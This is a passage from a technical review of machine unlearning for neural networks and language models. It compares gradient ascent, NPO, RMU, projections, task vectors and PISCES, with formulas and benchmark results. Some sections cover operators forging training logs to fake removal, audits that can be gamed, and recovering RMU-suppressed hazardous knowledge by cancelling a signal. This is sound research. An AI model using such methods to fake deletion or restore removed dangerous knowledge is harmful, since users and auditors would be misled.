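Thudi and colleagues argue that an auditor also cannot verify removal by asking for the training log and recomputing some of the steps. Such logs were originally a defence against model thieves, who have only the finished model and would have to invent an entire training run. An operator who wants to fake removal already has the real log and only needs to change the steps that used the deleted example. In a test with a small network for handwritten digits, the researchers searched for substitute batches without the example and reproduced individual steps with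 an error of about one in a million. Large batches made this easier.

Later work suggests that this kind of forgery is harder than it looked, which makes logs more useful as evidence. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that the substitute gradients are not close enough to the real ones to fool a careful verifier. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, suitable substitute data are so rare that random sampling would almost never find them.

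*zkUnlearner* (2025) instead uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a computation was correct without revealing the data behind it. It defends against two known ways of forging batches. X's log has no comparable protection, since an operator could replace both a record and the code used to check it.

### An audit of the model's answers

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose evidence of a different kind, which the provider computes from the original model and the unlearned one. For each answer of T tokens, the provider calculates

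G = (1/T) · Σ [log p₀(yₜ) − log pᵤ(yₜ)]

where p₀ and pᵤ are the probabilities that the original and the unlearned model give to token yₜ. A large G means that the answer has become much less likely. The audit score is the probability that a random answer from the forget set has a larger G than a random one from the retain set, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

Several of eleven approximate methods already scored close to 1 on TOFU, but raising the loss on the forget set scored 0.623 in one test. For methods with low scores, the provider adds a training stage called GapWiden, which pushes G towards at least 6 on the forget set and keeps it near zero on the retain set. A G of 6 means each token is about 400 times less likely on average. GapWiden raised the score of 0.623 to 1.

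But such a large gap can make the forgotten topics easy for outsiders to spot, so a second stage, GapVeil, hides it when the model answers questions. The original model drafts an answer, and the provider calculates G for the draft. If G is too high, the system rejects the draft and the original model tries again without the rejected content words. GapVeil works less well when the forget set and the retain set are similar. On the news articles in MUSE, the average score for retained knowledge fell from 0.569 to 0.380 because the filter also blocked correct answers.

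The audit is weak evidence of removal. It measures only the probability the models assign to certain answers, so a network that kept an answer behind a closed gate could get a perfect score. GapWiden also trains the model on the audit statistic itself, so a high score is unsurprising. A model properly retrained without the forgotten examples might even score worse, since it can often still predict the typical ones well.

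GapVeil keeps the original model in service with its knowledge intact and uses the unlearned model only to help filter the original's answers, so the system suppresses the information. The user also has to trust the provider's own calculation, so the problem that Thudi and colleagues raised remains unsolved. Tiwary and colleagues warn against using GapWiden for models with public weights, because someone with the weights could use the gap to extract the data that a user had asked to delete.

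## Methods that train the model away from its old answers

Most unlearning methods for language models briefly fine-tune a finished model with a loss that falls as the answers to be forgotten become less likely. They need no shards, checkpoints or logs, so they work on models that somebody else trained, and they take about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning. However, they don't guarantee that the information is gone from the weights.

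In their survey, Xu and colleagues give a general form for most of these losses:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ) + γ · D(θ)

The first term falls as the model θ moves away from its old answers, and the second rises if the model gets worse on the retain set. The optional third term grows with the model's distance from the original. The weights λ and γ set how much the last two terms count. Below, p(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives to answer y after question x, p₀(y|x) is the same probability in the original model, and η is the step size. The ordinary training loss is the cross-entropy ℓ(y|x) = −log p(y|x).

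### Gradient ascent

The oldest of these methods runs training backwards. Its loss is −ℓ(y|x), and each step moves the weights in the direction that makes the forgotten answer less likely:

θ ← θ + η∇ℓ(y|x)

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, first applied this to specific passages in language models. They chose 200-token passages that GPT-Neo models had memorized, then trained the models until they reproduced those passages no better than unseen text. For the largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, forgetting 32 passages lowered average accuracy on nine benchmarks only from 52.3 to 51.9 percent. For the smallest, with 125 million, accuracy fell from 43.4 to 39.9 percent, and the score on dialogue tests fell from 9.4 to 2.6.

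Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point because the cross-entropy it maximizes has no upper limit. Cross-entropy is lowest, at 0, when the model gives the old answer a probability p of 1. It rises as p falls, to 4.6 at p = 0.01 and 13.8 at p = 0.000001.

The steps don't get smaller either. Suppose the answer is a single token, and let s be the margin by which its score exceeds the combined score of all other tokens, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The gradient of the loss with respect to s is −(1 − p), so treating s as the quantity being trained, one step of ascent gives

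s ← s − η(1 − p)

With η = 1, this step lowers s by 0.1 when p is 0.9 and by 0.99 when p is 0.01, even though the model has practically stopped giving the answer by then. In ordinary training, the factor 1 − p shrinks as the model learns, so training slows down. In gradient ascent it grows to 1 and stays there, so the margin keeps falling at a constant rate, and the changes damage other abilities that use the same weights.

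Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. They tested gradient ascent on TOFU, the questions about invented authors. TOFU measures forget quality, which is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model with the retrained reference. A value near zero means the two models are easy to tell apart, and researchers count anything above 0.05 as success. When the forget set was 1 percent of the data, forget quality peaked at the sixth step of gradient ascent and then fell drastically. Stopping early would help, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when to stop.

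A high loss also doesn't show that the unwanted behaviour has gone. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, used gradient ascent to stop a model from giving harmful replies. After about 200 batches, the loss on the replies it was trained against had passed 60, but the model still replied harmfully. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, when its replies were blank space. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 per token, so if the 60 is a per-token average, as is usual, the model had made those exact wordings far less likely than chance while still producing other harmful ones. After a similar run, the model also answered ordinary questions with nonsense.

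### Adding a term for the retain set

Gradient difference, in use since 2022 according to Lizzo and Heck, combines ascent on the forget set with ordinary descent on the retain set. For a retained question and answer (x_r, y_r), the loss and the step are

L = −ℓ(y|x) + λℓ(y_r|x_r)

θ ← θ + η∇ℓ(y|x) − ηλ∇ℓ(y_r|x_r)

A variant replaces the retain loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's predictions on retained text and the current model's:

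L = −ℓ(y|x) + λ·KL(p₀ ‖ p)

θ ← θ + η∇ℓ(y|x) − ηλ∇KL(p₀ ‖ p)

The retain loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, whereas the divergence rises if the probability of any token changes. At the first step the two models are identical, so the divergence and its gradient are zero. That step is therefore plain gradient ascent, and the divergence can correct damage only in later steps.

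In both methods the forget term still has no lower limit, so the total loss can keep falling while the retained answers get worse. *TOFU* (2024), which introduced the dataset, tested both methods and called them weak baselines. After two rounds with the divergence term, the model answered a question about an invented writer's career with a sentence that broke off into repetitions of the word "running".

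### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues changed the forget term itself. They started from direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of training chatbots on pairs of answers that makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Their method, negative preference optimization (NPO), treats the forgotten answer as the rejected one and drops the preferred one:

L = (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

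Here p and p₀ are the probabilities of the forgotten answer, and β is a positive number that the operator chooses. The loss falls towards 0 as p does, so it has a lower limit. Its step is a gradient-ascent step multiplied by a weight W:

θ ← θ + ηW∇ℓ(y|x), with W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

Suppose the original model gave a one-token answer a probability of 0.9, and let β = 1. The table shows how much one step with η = 1 lowers the margin s as p falls.

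| Current p | Gradient ascent | NPO weight W | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.0022 | 0.0022 |

With a smaller β, the weight fades more slowly, and as β approaches 0, the method becomes gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, W is still 0.78 when p is 0.01. The weight fades sooner for longer answers, because p is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens. If each token in a 20-token answer becomes half as likely, p/p₀ is about one in a million, and W is 0.4 even with β = 0.1.

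For a simple two-class model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the original weights grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, so it doesn't strictly cover their language-model experiments, which used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales gradients. NPO was still much more stable than gradient ascent in those experiments.

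The weight starts at 1 for every answer because the current model is at first the same as the original. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, point out that NPO therefore begins as gradient ascent and can do much of its damage in the early rounds. They also found that it handled short answers worse than long ones, with a forget quality of 0.58 on the shorter half of a TOFU forget set and 0.81 on the longer half. Their alternative, SimNPO, leaves out the original model and divides by the number of tokens in the answer, |y|:

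L = (2/β) · log(1 + p^(β/|y|))

θ ← θ + ηW′∇ℓ(y|x), with W′ = (1/|y|) · 2p^(β/|y|) / (1 + p^(β/|y|))

The gradient of ℓ is a sum over tokens. Dividing by |y| turns the sum into an average, so a long answer doesn't contribute more just because it has more tokens.

### Training on a different answer

NPO makes the old answer less likely but doesn't specify a new one, so the model may fall back on gibberish. The simplest remedy is to train it on a refusal, y_idk, such as "I don't know":

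L = ℓ(y_idk|x) + λℓ(y_r|x_r)

θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(y_idk|x) − ηλ∇ℓ(y_r|x_r)

*TOFU* used a hundred versions of this reply. Both terms are ordinary training losses with a minimum, so training doesn't diverge. But the old answer doesn't appear in the loss. Its first token becomes less likely because the refusal takes up most of the probability, but the loss doesn't directly lower the probability of the tokens that would have followed. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also tended to say they didn't know when asked common-sense questions.

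Random-label training uses the same step but replaces the refusal with random tokens. Over many random tokens, the average loss is lowest when the model gives every token equal probability. Training therefore has a definite end point, but a poor one, because the retrained reference model would still write a grammatical sentence. Yao and colleagues instead paired the questions to be forgotten with answers to unrelated questions, and combined this with gradient ascent.

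AltPO, from Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, trains the model on plausible falsehoods. The original model rewrites each forgotten answer with the facts changed, so a writer of historical fiction might become a writer of romance. DPO then makes the invented answer y_a more likely relative to the old one. If r is p/p₀ for the old answer and r_a is the same ratio for the invented one, the loss and the step are

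L = (2/β) · log(1 + (r/r_a)^β) + λℓ(y_r|x_r)

θ ← θ + ηV[∇ℓ(y|x) − ∇ℓ(y_a|x)] − ηλ∇ℓ(y_r|x_r), with V = 2/(1 + (r_a/r)^β)

V starts at 1 and decreases as the invented answer becomes more likely relative to the old one. With only one invented answer per question, the model would learn to repeat it confidently, so Mekala and colleagues generate several.

They compared four methods, each with a retain term, on a forget set of 10 percent of TOFU. The last column gives another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how sensible the replies to the forgotten questions were and how well they fitted the question.

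| Model | Forget quality | Utility | Sensible replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 1.0 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00004 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| "I don't know", with DPO | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

NPO's forget quality was almost as high as AltPO's, even though most of its replies were poor. This is because forget quality depends on the probabilities the model gives to prepared sentences, not on the text the model writes.

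Researchers disagree about whether a model should invent answers. Yao and colleagues prefer no answer to a false one, and they accept even nonsense when the urgent task is to stop harmful replies with few resources. Mekala and colleagues want the model to behave like one that never saw the data, which would probably make something up. They add that nonsense can reveal which topics somebody wanted removed. Their argument suits privacy requests, but for a medical chatbot an invented answer could be worse than a refusal.

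By 2026, researchers used plain gradient ascent mainly as a baseline, and Lizzo and Heck described it as "notoriously unstable at scale". The broader family of methods was still standard. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2026), Xu, Yue and colleagues treat gradient ascent, its two variants with a retain term, NPO with and without one, and random labels as the canonical methods. *Replay What Matters* (2026) compares its own method with gradient difference, the divergence variant, refusal training, DPO, NPO and mismatched replies. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) still covers NPO, and *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) uses SimNPO as a baseline. Researchers have also kept improving gradient ascent itself, as in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025).

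### What these losses leave unspecified

All the forget terms above are computed only from the probabilities the model assigns to certain strings of text. If two models assign those strings the same probabilities, their forget loss is the same, even if one has lost the fact and the other has only masked it. Training can therefore lower the loss whether or not it removes the fact.

The toy network with a gate shows how training can produce masking. Suppose the gate g multiplies 100 stored facts instead of two, with every weight at 1, and the operator wants the network to forget them all. The loss for each fact is ½(output)², and the step size is 0.01. Each fact adds 1 to the gate's gradient, for a total of 100, while the gradient for each stored fact is only 1. After one step, the gate is at 0 and each fact is at 0.99. All the outputs are now 0, so the loss and every gradient are also 0, and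 training stops with 99 percent of each stored value intact. The gate changed most only because all the forgotten answers depended on it.

A retain term would prevent this solution if retained facts used the same gate, but not if the gate closed only when the forgotten topic came up, because the retained answers would then stay the same. Terms that keep the model close to the original can favour masking if it changes the model less than removing the fact would.

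A small change close to the output can also hide a fact, as in the digit classifier that lost only its score for 9. If a language model's last layer lowers the score of the one-token answer by 7 whenever the topic comes up, the answer's probability drops from 0.9 to 0.008. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu and colleagues use an approximation for small weight changes to argue that even a slight adjustment to the final scores can sharply reduce accuracy.

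Training a model against particular strings can also leave it able to answer questions about their content. Fan and colleagues used NPO on the news articles in MUSE. The model's score for continuing the articles word for word fell from 58.3 to 2.5, far below the retrained reference's 20.8. But its score on questions about their content fell only from 62.9 to 56.9, while the reference scored 33.3. SimNPO lowered the question score to 44.8, still well above the reference.

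### The trade-off between forgetting and utility

Part of the damage comes from the forgotten text. Qiu and colleagues note that many of its tokens have nothing to do with the target. In the sentence "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", only the last two words reveal her genre, but gradient ascent also makes "writes in the genre of" less likely, and the model needs that phrase to describe other authors. Some newer methods therefore select the important tokens or give them more weight.

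The damage is worst for knowledge similar to the forgotten material. When *TOFU* used gradient difference to unlearn 5 percent of its invented authors, answers about the remaining invented authors got much worse, answers about real authors deteriorated less, and answers about world facts hardly changed.

An overall utility score can hide this. In Fan and colleagues' experiments with the same share of authors, NPO lowered utility only from 0.62 to 0.57, but the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones for the retained invented authors fell from 0.98 to 0.47. SimNPO's overlap was 0.54, and the retrained reference scored 0.97. Utility fell less because it also includes answers about real authors and world facts, which barely changed. So even the methods with the best forget quality lost about half of what they were supposed to keep about the subjects most similar to the forgotten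 ones.

When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight on the retain set from 0 to 5 in NPO, utility rose throughout, but forget quality improved only up to a weight of 2 and then fell. They suspect that the retain term preserves the usual form of an answer, so the model gives a wrong name instead of breaking down as the retrained reference would. Larger forget sets needed more weight. With a weight of 5 for forgetting half of the data and 12 for forgetting nine-tenths, NPO passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality and kept utility above 0.55. The other methods already struggled to forget a tenth.

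### Deletion requests one after another

Operators receive unlearning requests over time, so each round of unlearning starts from the weights the last one left. In the earliest experiments, Jang and colleagues (2022) found that forgetting 128 passages at once damaged models of every size tested, but forgetting them in four groups of 32 did almost no harm. The earlier groups stayed forgotten, and the later ones took less training to forget.

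*Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (2024) reports that earlier methods significantly degrade a model over repeated rounds of unlearning. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* tested the language model Yi-6B with 100 successive requests to forget scientific abstracts and computer code. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy was 78.9 percent on the forget set and 65.5 percent on the retain set. The table shows both accuracies after the last request, with the forget set first, for two learning rates.

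| Method | Learning rate 0.000003 | Learning rate 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 16.8 / 14.4 | 9.1 / 6.2 |
| Gradient difference | 78.8 / 65.5 | 3.6 / 3.1 |
| Ascent with KL term | 3.8 / 3.2 | 9.1 / 6.2 |
| NPO | 78.3 / 64.1 | 51.0 / 52.3 |
| NPO with KL term | 78.8 / 65.5 | 77.6 / 64.3 |
| Random labels | 0.4 / 0.7 | 0.1 / 0.4 |

None of the twelve runs removed the forget set and kept the rest. Most either changed almost nothing or destroyed both, and a slightly higher learning rate moved gradient difference from the first outcome to the second. NPO at the higher rate came closest to selective forgetting, losing 28 points on the forget set and 13 on the retain set. Gradient ascent at the lower rate still scored 65.4 and 54.0 after a single request, so most of its damage built up over the later requests. Jang and colleagues stopped each round as soon as the passages met their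 threshold and ran only four rounds, which may explain why their models still worked.

Liu, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*, avoid the accumulation by keeping tasks separate. In one example, a household robot learns to help with a patient's medical treatment and must completely forget what it learned before a friend visits. Their system stores extra models for tasks that the user may later withdraw, which makes exact unlearning possible but requires more storage. As with shards, the operator has to set this up before training.

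## Methods that change activations or selected weights

A loss computed from output probabilities does not specify where in the network the change happens. An operator can narrow this down by changing the activations of a chosen layer or only the weights that seem to hold the target knowledge. Either way, the operator has to assume that the knowledge has a location, or at least passes through a point where a method can intercept it.

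The two main parts of each layer in a language model are attention, which moves information between the tokens of a text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then processes each token separately. A token's hidden state passes through all the layers, and each part adds its output to it. An MLP consists of many neurons. Each neuron has input weights, which determine how strongly it responds to the hidden state, and an output vector, which it adds to the hidden state in proportion to that response.

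### Pushing activations off course

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles a model's activations when it processes text about an unwanted topic. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with 4,157 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy measure of knowledge useful in making biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They had no list of training examples to delete, so they used a sample of biology papers and documents from the code-sharing site GitHub as the forget set, and general text from Wikipedia as the retain set.

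The method picks a layer ℓ and a random direction u of length 1, which stays fixed throughout training. Let h(t) be the hidden state of token t at that layer, and h₀(t) the same hidden state in the original model. For T_f tokens of forget text and T_r tokens of retain text, the loss is

L = (1/T_f) · Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · (1/T_r) · Σ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

The first term pulls every hidden state on forget text towards the same point, c·u, where the number c makes the vector unusually long. The second term, weighted by α, keeps the hidden states on retain text where they were. In Li and colleagues' experiments, later layers had trouble processing such large activations. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, showed theoretically that moving the hidden states this way makes the model less confident about each next token,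 which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

On the language model Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7 to 31.2 percent and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0 to 28.2 percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent on either set. The score on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1, but accuracy dropped sharply in virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the forget set. Xu and colleagues point out in their survey that the second term protects only what the retain text covers.

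Training changes only layer ℓ and the two layers before it, out of 32 in Zephyr-7B. If the first term reached zero, every token of forget text would have the same hidden state at layer ℓ, so the later layers would lack the information needed to look up facts. But any facts stored in those later layers would still be in their weights, as in the toy network whose gate comes before the stored values. Facts stored in the earliest layers would also remain. Li and colleagues write that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes so few layers.

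An informal research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, supports this suspicion for the Zephyr model. On hazardous questions, the changed neurons add a large, nearly constant signal that makes the model's activations suddenly grow at the targeted layer. Cancelling that signal restored about 71 percent of the lost biology score and 45 percent of the lost cybersecurity score. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* also found a substantial recovery in biology. Much of the apparent forgetting was therefore interference, though the unrecovered part may be real loss. RMU's code changes the neurons' output vectors but not their input weights, so neurons that once contributed facts may now contribute the interfering signal. The note's preliminary tests of that explanation were inconclusive.

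The interference also depends on the model recognising the topic. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) found that a single token from the forget set can make the model misbehave on an otherwise harmless question, and compares such tokens to backdoor triggers. The direction in which RMU pushes the activations seems to matter less. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), RMU still worked when it used a direction associated with truthful answers instead of a random one, and the model also became more truthful.

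### Projecting a topic out of the hidden state

A projection removes a chosen direction from the hidden state instead of adding a signal to it. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, insert one after selected layers. If the rows of a matrix Q are perpendicular directions of length 1, the projection is

P = I − QᵀQ

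where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. For example, let Q contain the single direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The hidden state (3, 4, 2) extends 5 units along it, so the projection subtracts (3, 4, 0) and leaves (0, 0, 2). The hidden state (−3, −4, 2) also becomes (0, 0, 2). If the two states stood for different answers, the next layer could no longer tell them apart.

Wu and colleagues choose the directions using hidden states from 200 forget examples and 200 retain examples. They remove the parts of the forget states that lie along directions the retain states use, then take the main directions that remain. Training then adjusts Q with a form of gradient difference. In the standard setting, each topic takes up only two directions in the 4,096-dimensional hidden state of their main model, LLaMA2-7B.

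The projection leaves the original weights unchanged. Wu and colleagues attach it with a hook, which is code that changes the hidden state while the model runs. Anyone who has the files and can run the model without the hook therefore has the original model, with all its knowledge.

The projections were meant to stop later unlearning requests from undoing earlier ones. Using gradient ascent to make LLaMA2-7B forget school biology lowered its accuracy on biology from 0.640 to 0.363. That accuracy rose to 0.411 after the model was made to also forget chemistry, and to 0.447 after physics. At most layers, the gradients for different subjects pointed in partly opposite directions. Projections avoid this conflict because removing another direction does not restore one already removed. After four subjects, the projected model scored 0.30 on the forgotten questions, about the same as guessing (0.31).

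Wu and colleagues also tested relearning. They made models forget questions about how genes determine traits, then trained them on other biology questions, about classification and heredity. Most methods had brought accuracy below 0.4, close to the guessing level of 0.35. After one pass through the new data, most of these models were already above 0.45. After five passes, the lowest of them was at 0.506, while the projected model was at 0.383.

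The reason for this clear difference is uncertain. Wu and colleagues don't state whether the further training could change the projection. If it couldn't, the projected model had to relearn the topic with the projection still in place, while the other models only had to reverse a change to their weights. The test also has no reference model that never learned the topic, so lessons about heredity may account for part of the rise to 0.5.

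Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, build a projection into the weights themselves. They record what the MLP in a chosen layer adds to the hidden state for each fact to be forgotten, then multiply the matrix W that holds the output vectors by a new matrix D:

W′ = DW, with D = PD̃

P removes the recorded directions, so this MLP's output can no longer contain them. D̃ steers the MLP's output towards a neutral signal, such as end-of-text, while keeping its output for a large sample of other facts nearly unchanged. The method does not modify attention or the layers the operator did not choose.

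When applied to 50 facts at a time, this reduced Llama 3.1 8B's average probability of giving the old answers to zero on one dataset. For 1,000 facts, Lin and colleagues add a correction to W instead of multiplying it. On Llama 3.2 3B, this version lowered the probability from 22.1 percent to zero on the same dataset, but only from 33.8 to 25.3 percent on another. Nobody can detach this change from the model, but W′ consists of ordinary weights, so later training could make the layer write in the removed directions again.

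### Subtracting a task vector

A task vector is a direction in the space of all the weights. To obtain one, the operator fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted material and subtracts the original weights θ₀ from the fine-tuned ones θ₁. The operator then moves the original model the opposite way:

τ = θ₁ − θ₀

θᵤ = θ₀ − λτ

λ sets how far the weights move. The method can change every weight that the fine-tuning changed, and it leaves the others alone. The knowledge doesn't have to be in a particular layer or neuron, but the method assumes that moving the weights against τ undoes the unwanted learning and little else.

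After a single step of fine-tuning with step size η, the task vector τ equals −η∇ℓ, so subtracting it is a step of gradient ascent. After many steps, τ is the sum of the updates. It reflects what the model would learn next from the material, which may not be what it has already learned. If the model already gives an answer a probability of 0.99, fine-tuning on that answer barely changes the weights. In the toy network with a gate, the error on fact A is zero before unlearning, so τ is also zero and subtracting it removes nothing. The method may therefore suit a tendency that further training can strengthen, such as a toxic tone, better than a date the model already predicts perfectly.

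Subtraction with λ = 1 removes everything when the unwanted data came in the last stage of training and the operator has saved the weights from before and after it, because it restores the earlier weights. If other training followed, subtraction no longer removes the data's influence cleanly, since later training builds on earlier changes. For a series of copyright requests, Xu and colleagues describe SSU, which identifies the weight updates tied to the unwanted content and combines their removal with random-label training.

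### Picking out weights by their importance

SalUn, a method for image classifiers and image generators, uses gradients to choose which weights to change during unlearning. It computes the gradient of a forgetting loss at the original weights. Weights whose gradient magnitude exceeds a threshold are called salient, and the rest are frozen. An ordinary unlearning method, such as random-label training, then updates only the salient weights. The assumption is that the weights with the strongest immediate effect on the forgotten answers are the ones that store them.

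Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) needs no training at all. It estimates the importance of each weight from its Fisher information, the average squared effect of a small change in the weight on the log-probability of the answer. Let F_f be a weight's importance for the forget set and F its importance for all the training data. If F_f is more than a times F, the method shrinks the weight θ:

θ ← θ · min(1, b · F/F_f)

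Here a and b are numbers that the operator chooses. Weights below the threshold stay the same.

The toy network shows why the comparison with F is useful. Suppose the operator wants to remove fact A and keep fact B. The gate g and the stored value vA affect the answer to A equally, so a test based only on the forget set, like SalUn's, selects both. Across both facts, though, the gate matters twice as much as vA, so F_f/F is 1 for the gate and 2 for vA. With a = 1.8 and b = 0.1, SSD does not change the gate and shrinks vA from 1 to 0.05, which removes almost all of fact A from the weights without affecting fact B.

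This works because the toy network stores each fact separately. If a retained fact C also used vA, F_f/F for vA would fall to 1.5, and SSD would leave fact A in place. A lower threshold would remove A but damage C.

SSD had mixed results in Goel and colleagues' experiments with corrupted images. Li and colleagues found that it lowered Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy by 13.5 points, to 50.2 percent, and its MMLU accuracy by 17.4 points, to 40.7 percent. SSD therefore damaged general knowledge more than the hazardous knowledge it was meant to remove, which suggests that its importance scores did not separate the two.

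### Editing a concept inside the weights

Single weights and neurons may be the wrong units to edit, because a neuron's output vector often mixes several concepts and one concept can be spread over many neurons. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces PISCES, a method that breaks the output vectors into smaller pieces before editing them.

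PISCES relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable theme. To erase a concept such as baseball, PISCES first computes which tokens each feature makes more or less likely. It keeps the features whose tokens mostly belong to the concept, and a person checks the list. It then finds the neurons whose output vectors contain those features strongly, changes the features there, and writes the rebuilt vectors back into the model. The neurons' input weights, the attention layers and all other output vectors stay the same.

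PISCES sets a feature to −μm, where m is the feature's largest value in any output vector and μ, which is zero or positive, sets the strength of the edit. When μ is above zero, the edit does more than zero out the feature, because it makes the neuron push against the concept. The edit can therefore both remove the old content and suppress what other parts of the model still contribute, and the output alone doesn't distinguish these effects.

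Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts from two models. To test relearning, they trained the edited models on each concept's Wikipedia article after removing any text that contained the answers to the test questions. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's. MEMIT is an older method that edits a list of facts directly in the weights.

| Model | Method | Concept after erasure | Concept after relearning | Similar topics after erasure |
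|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | RMU | 21.8 | 79.4 | 77.2 |
| | MEMIT | 16.1 | 52.1 | 38.0 |
| | PISCES | 14.3 | 51.5 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 8.3 | 93.2 | 86.7 |
| | MEMIT | 24.5 | 100.8 | 58.7 |
| | PISCES | 7.7 | 65.4 | 87.6 |

Relearning restored less knowledge after PISCES than after RMU, and PISCES also did less damage to knowledge of similar topics. On Gemma, MEMIT resisted relearning as well as PISCES did, but it destroyed much of the model's other knowledge. Even with PISCES, retraining on text that did not contain the answers restored more than half of the original accuracy, so much of the knowledge probably survived the edit.

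PISCES has less of an advantage when the only measure is whether the model still answers correctly. On eight concepts, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) measured remaining accuracy on open-ended questions at 6.5 percent for PISCES and 8.2 percent for RMU on Gemma, and at 5.3 percent for PISCES and 4.8 percent for RMU on Llama.

### Choosing a layer for each input

RMU acts at the same layer for every piece of forget text. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, asked whether one layer can suit every piece. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on all the invented authors in TOFU and trained a reference model without 5 percent of them. The reference model correctly predicted 61 percent of the tokens in answers about the omitted authors, presumably because many of those tokens are ordinary words. They then replaced a single vector, the reference model's hidden state at one layer, with the fully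 trained model's while the reference model was processing a question. It then predicted every token correctly.

The remaining layers of the reference model had never learned the forgotten facts, so the transplanted vector must have carried the answer. Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier layers form the answer and later layers only read it out. The layer where the answer finishes forming varies widely from token to token.

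An operator usually has no reference model to test this with. TULIP instead applies the model's final layer directly to the hidden states of earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. It takes the earliest layer from which the forgotten token remains the top prediction all the way to the end. At that layer, the forget loss is

L = cos²(h, w)

where h is the normalised hidden state and w is the vector that the final layer uses to score the token. The loss is zero when the two are perpendicular, so that the hidden state no longer favours the token. Its gradient changes only the layers up to that point. A retain term holds the hidden states on retain text steady in every layer.

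On the 5 percent forget set, TULIP reached a forget quality of 0.89, compared with 0.24 for NPO and 0.14 for RMU, and kept utility at 0.94. When asked for the name of a forgotten author, the model gave the same wrong name as the reference model. The choice of layer accounts for part of the gain. The same loss did worse when Kim and colleagues applied it at any single fixed layer, or earlier or later than the estimated point. In a single run, choosing RMU's layer separately for each input raised its forget quality from 0.09 to 0.39.

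TULIP's lead on hazardous knowledge is less certain. Kim and colleagues report that Zephyr-7B answered 37.0 percent of the biology questions correctly after TULIP and 45.2 percent after RMU. But Li and colleagues had used RMU to reduce the same model's accuracy to 31.2 percent while preserving more of its MMLU score, so Kim and colleagues may have tuned their RMU baseline poorly. TULIP's forget quality on TOFU also fell to 0.30 when they rounded the weights to 4 bits, although it held up well against reworded questions.

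### Whether knowledge can be located

Some evidence suggests that facts have a rough location in the network. Lin and colleagues chose their layers by causal tracing. They garbled the subject of a prompt so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations of one MLP at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. The strongest effects came from neighbouring layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that erasure worked better for concepts whose features matched them closely, with a correlation of −0.72 between the closeness of the match and the accuracy that remained after erasure. Golf and baseball had clear features and were easier to erase than uranium, which lacked them.

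Causal tracing and transplanting hidden states show where an answer passes through the network, which may differ from where the weights store it. A hidden state in the middle of the network contains what all the earlier layers have written to it. If transplanting that state produces the answer, the answer was present by that point, but any of the earlier layers may have contributed it.

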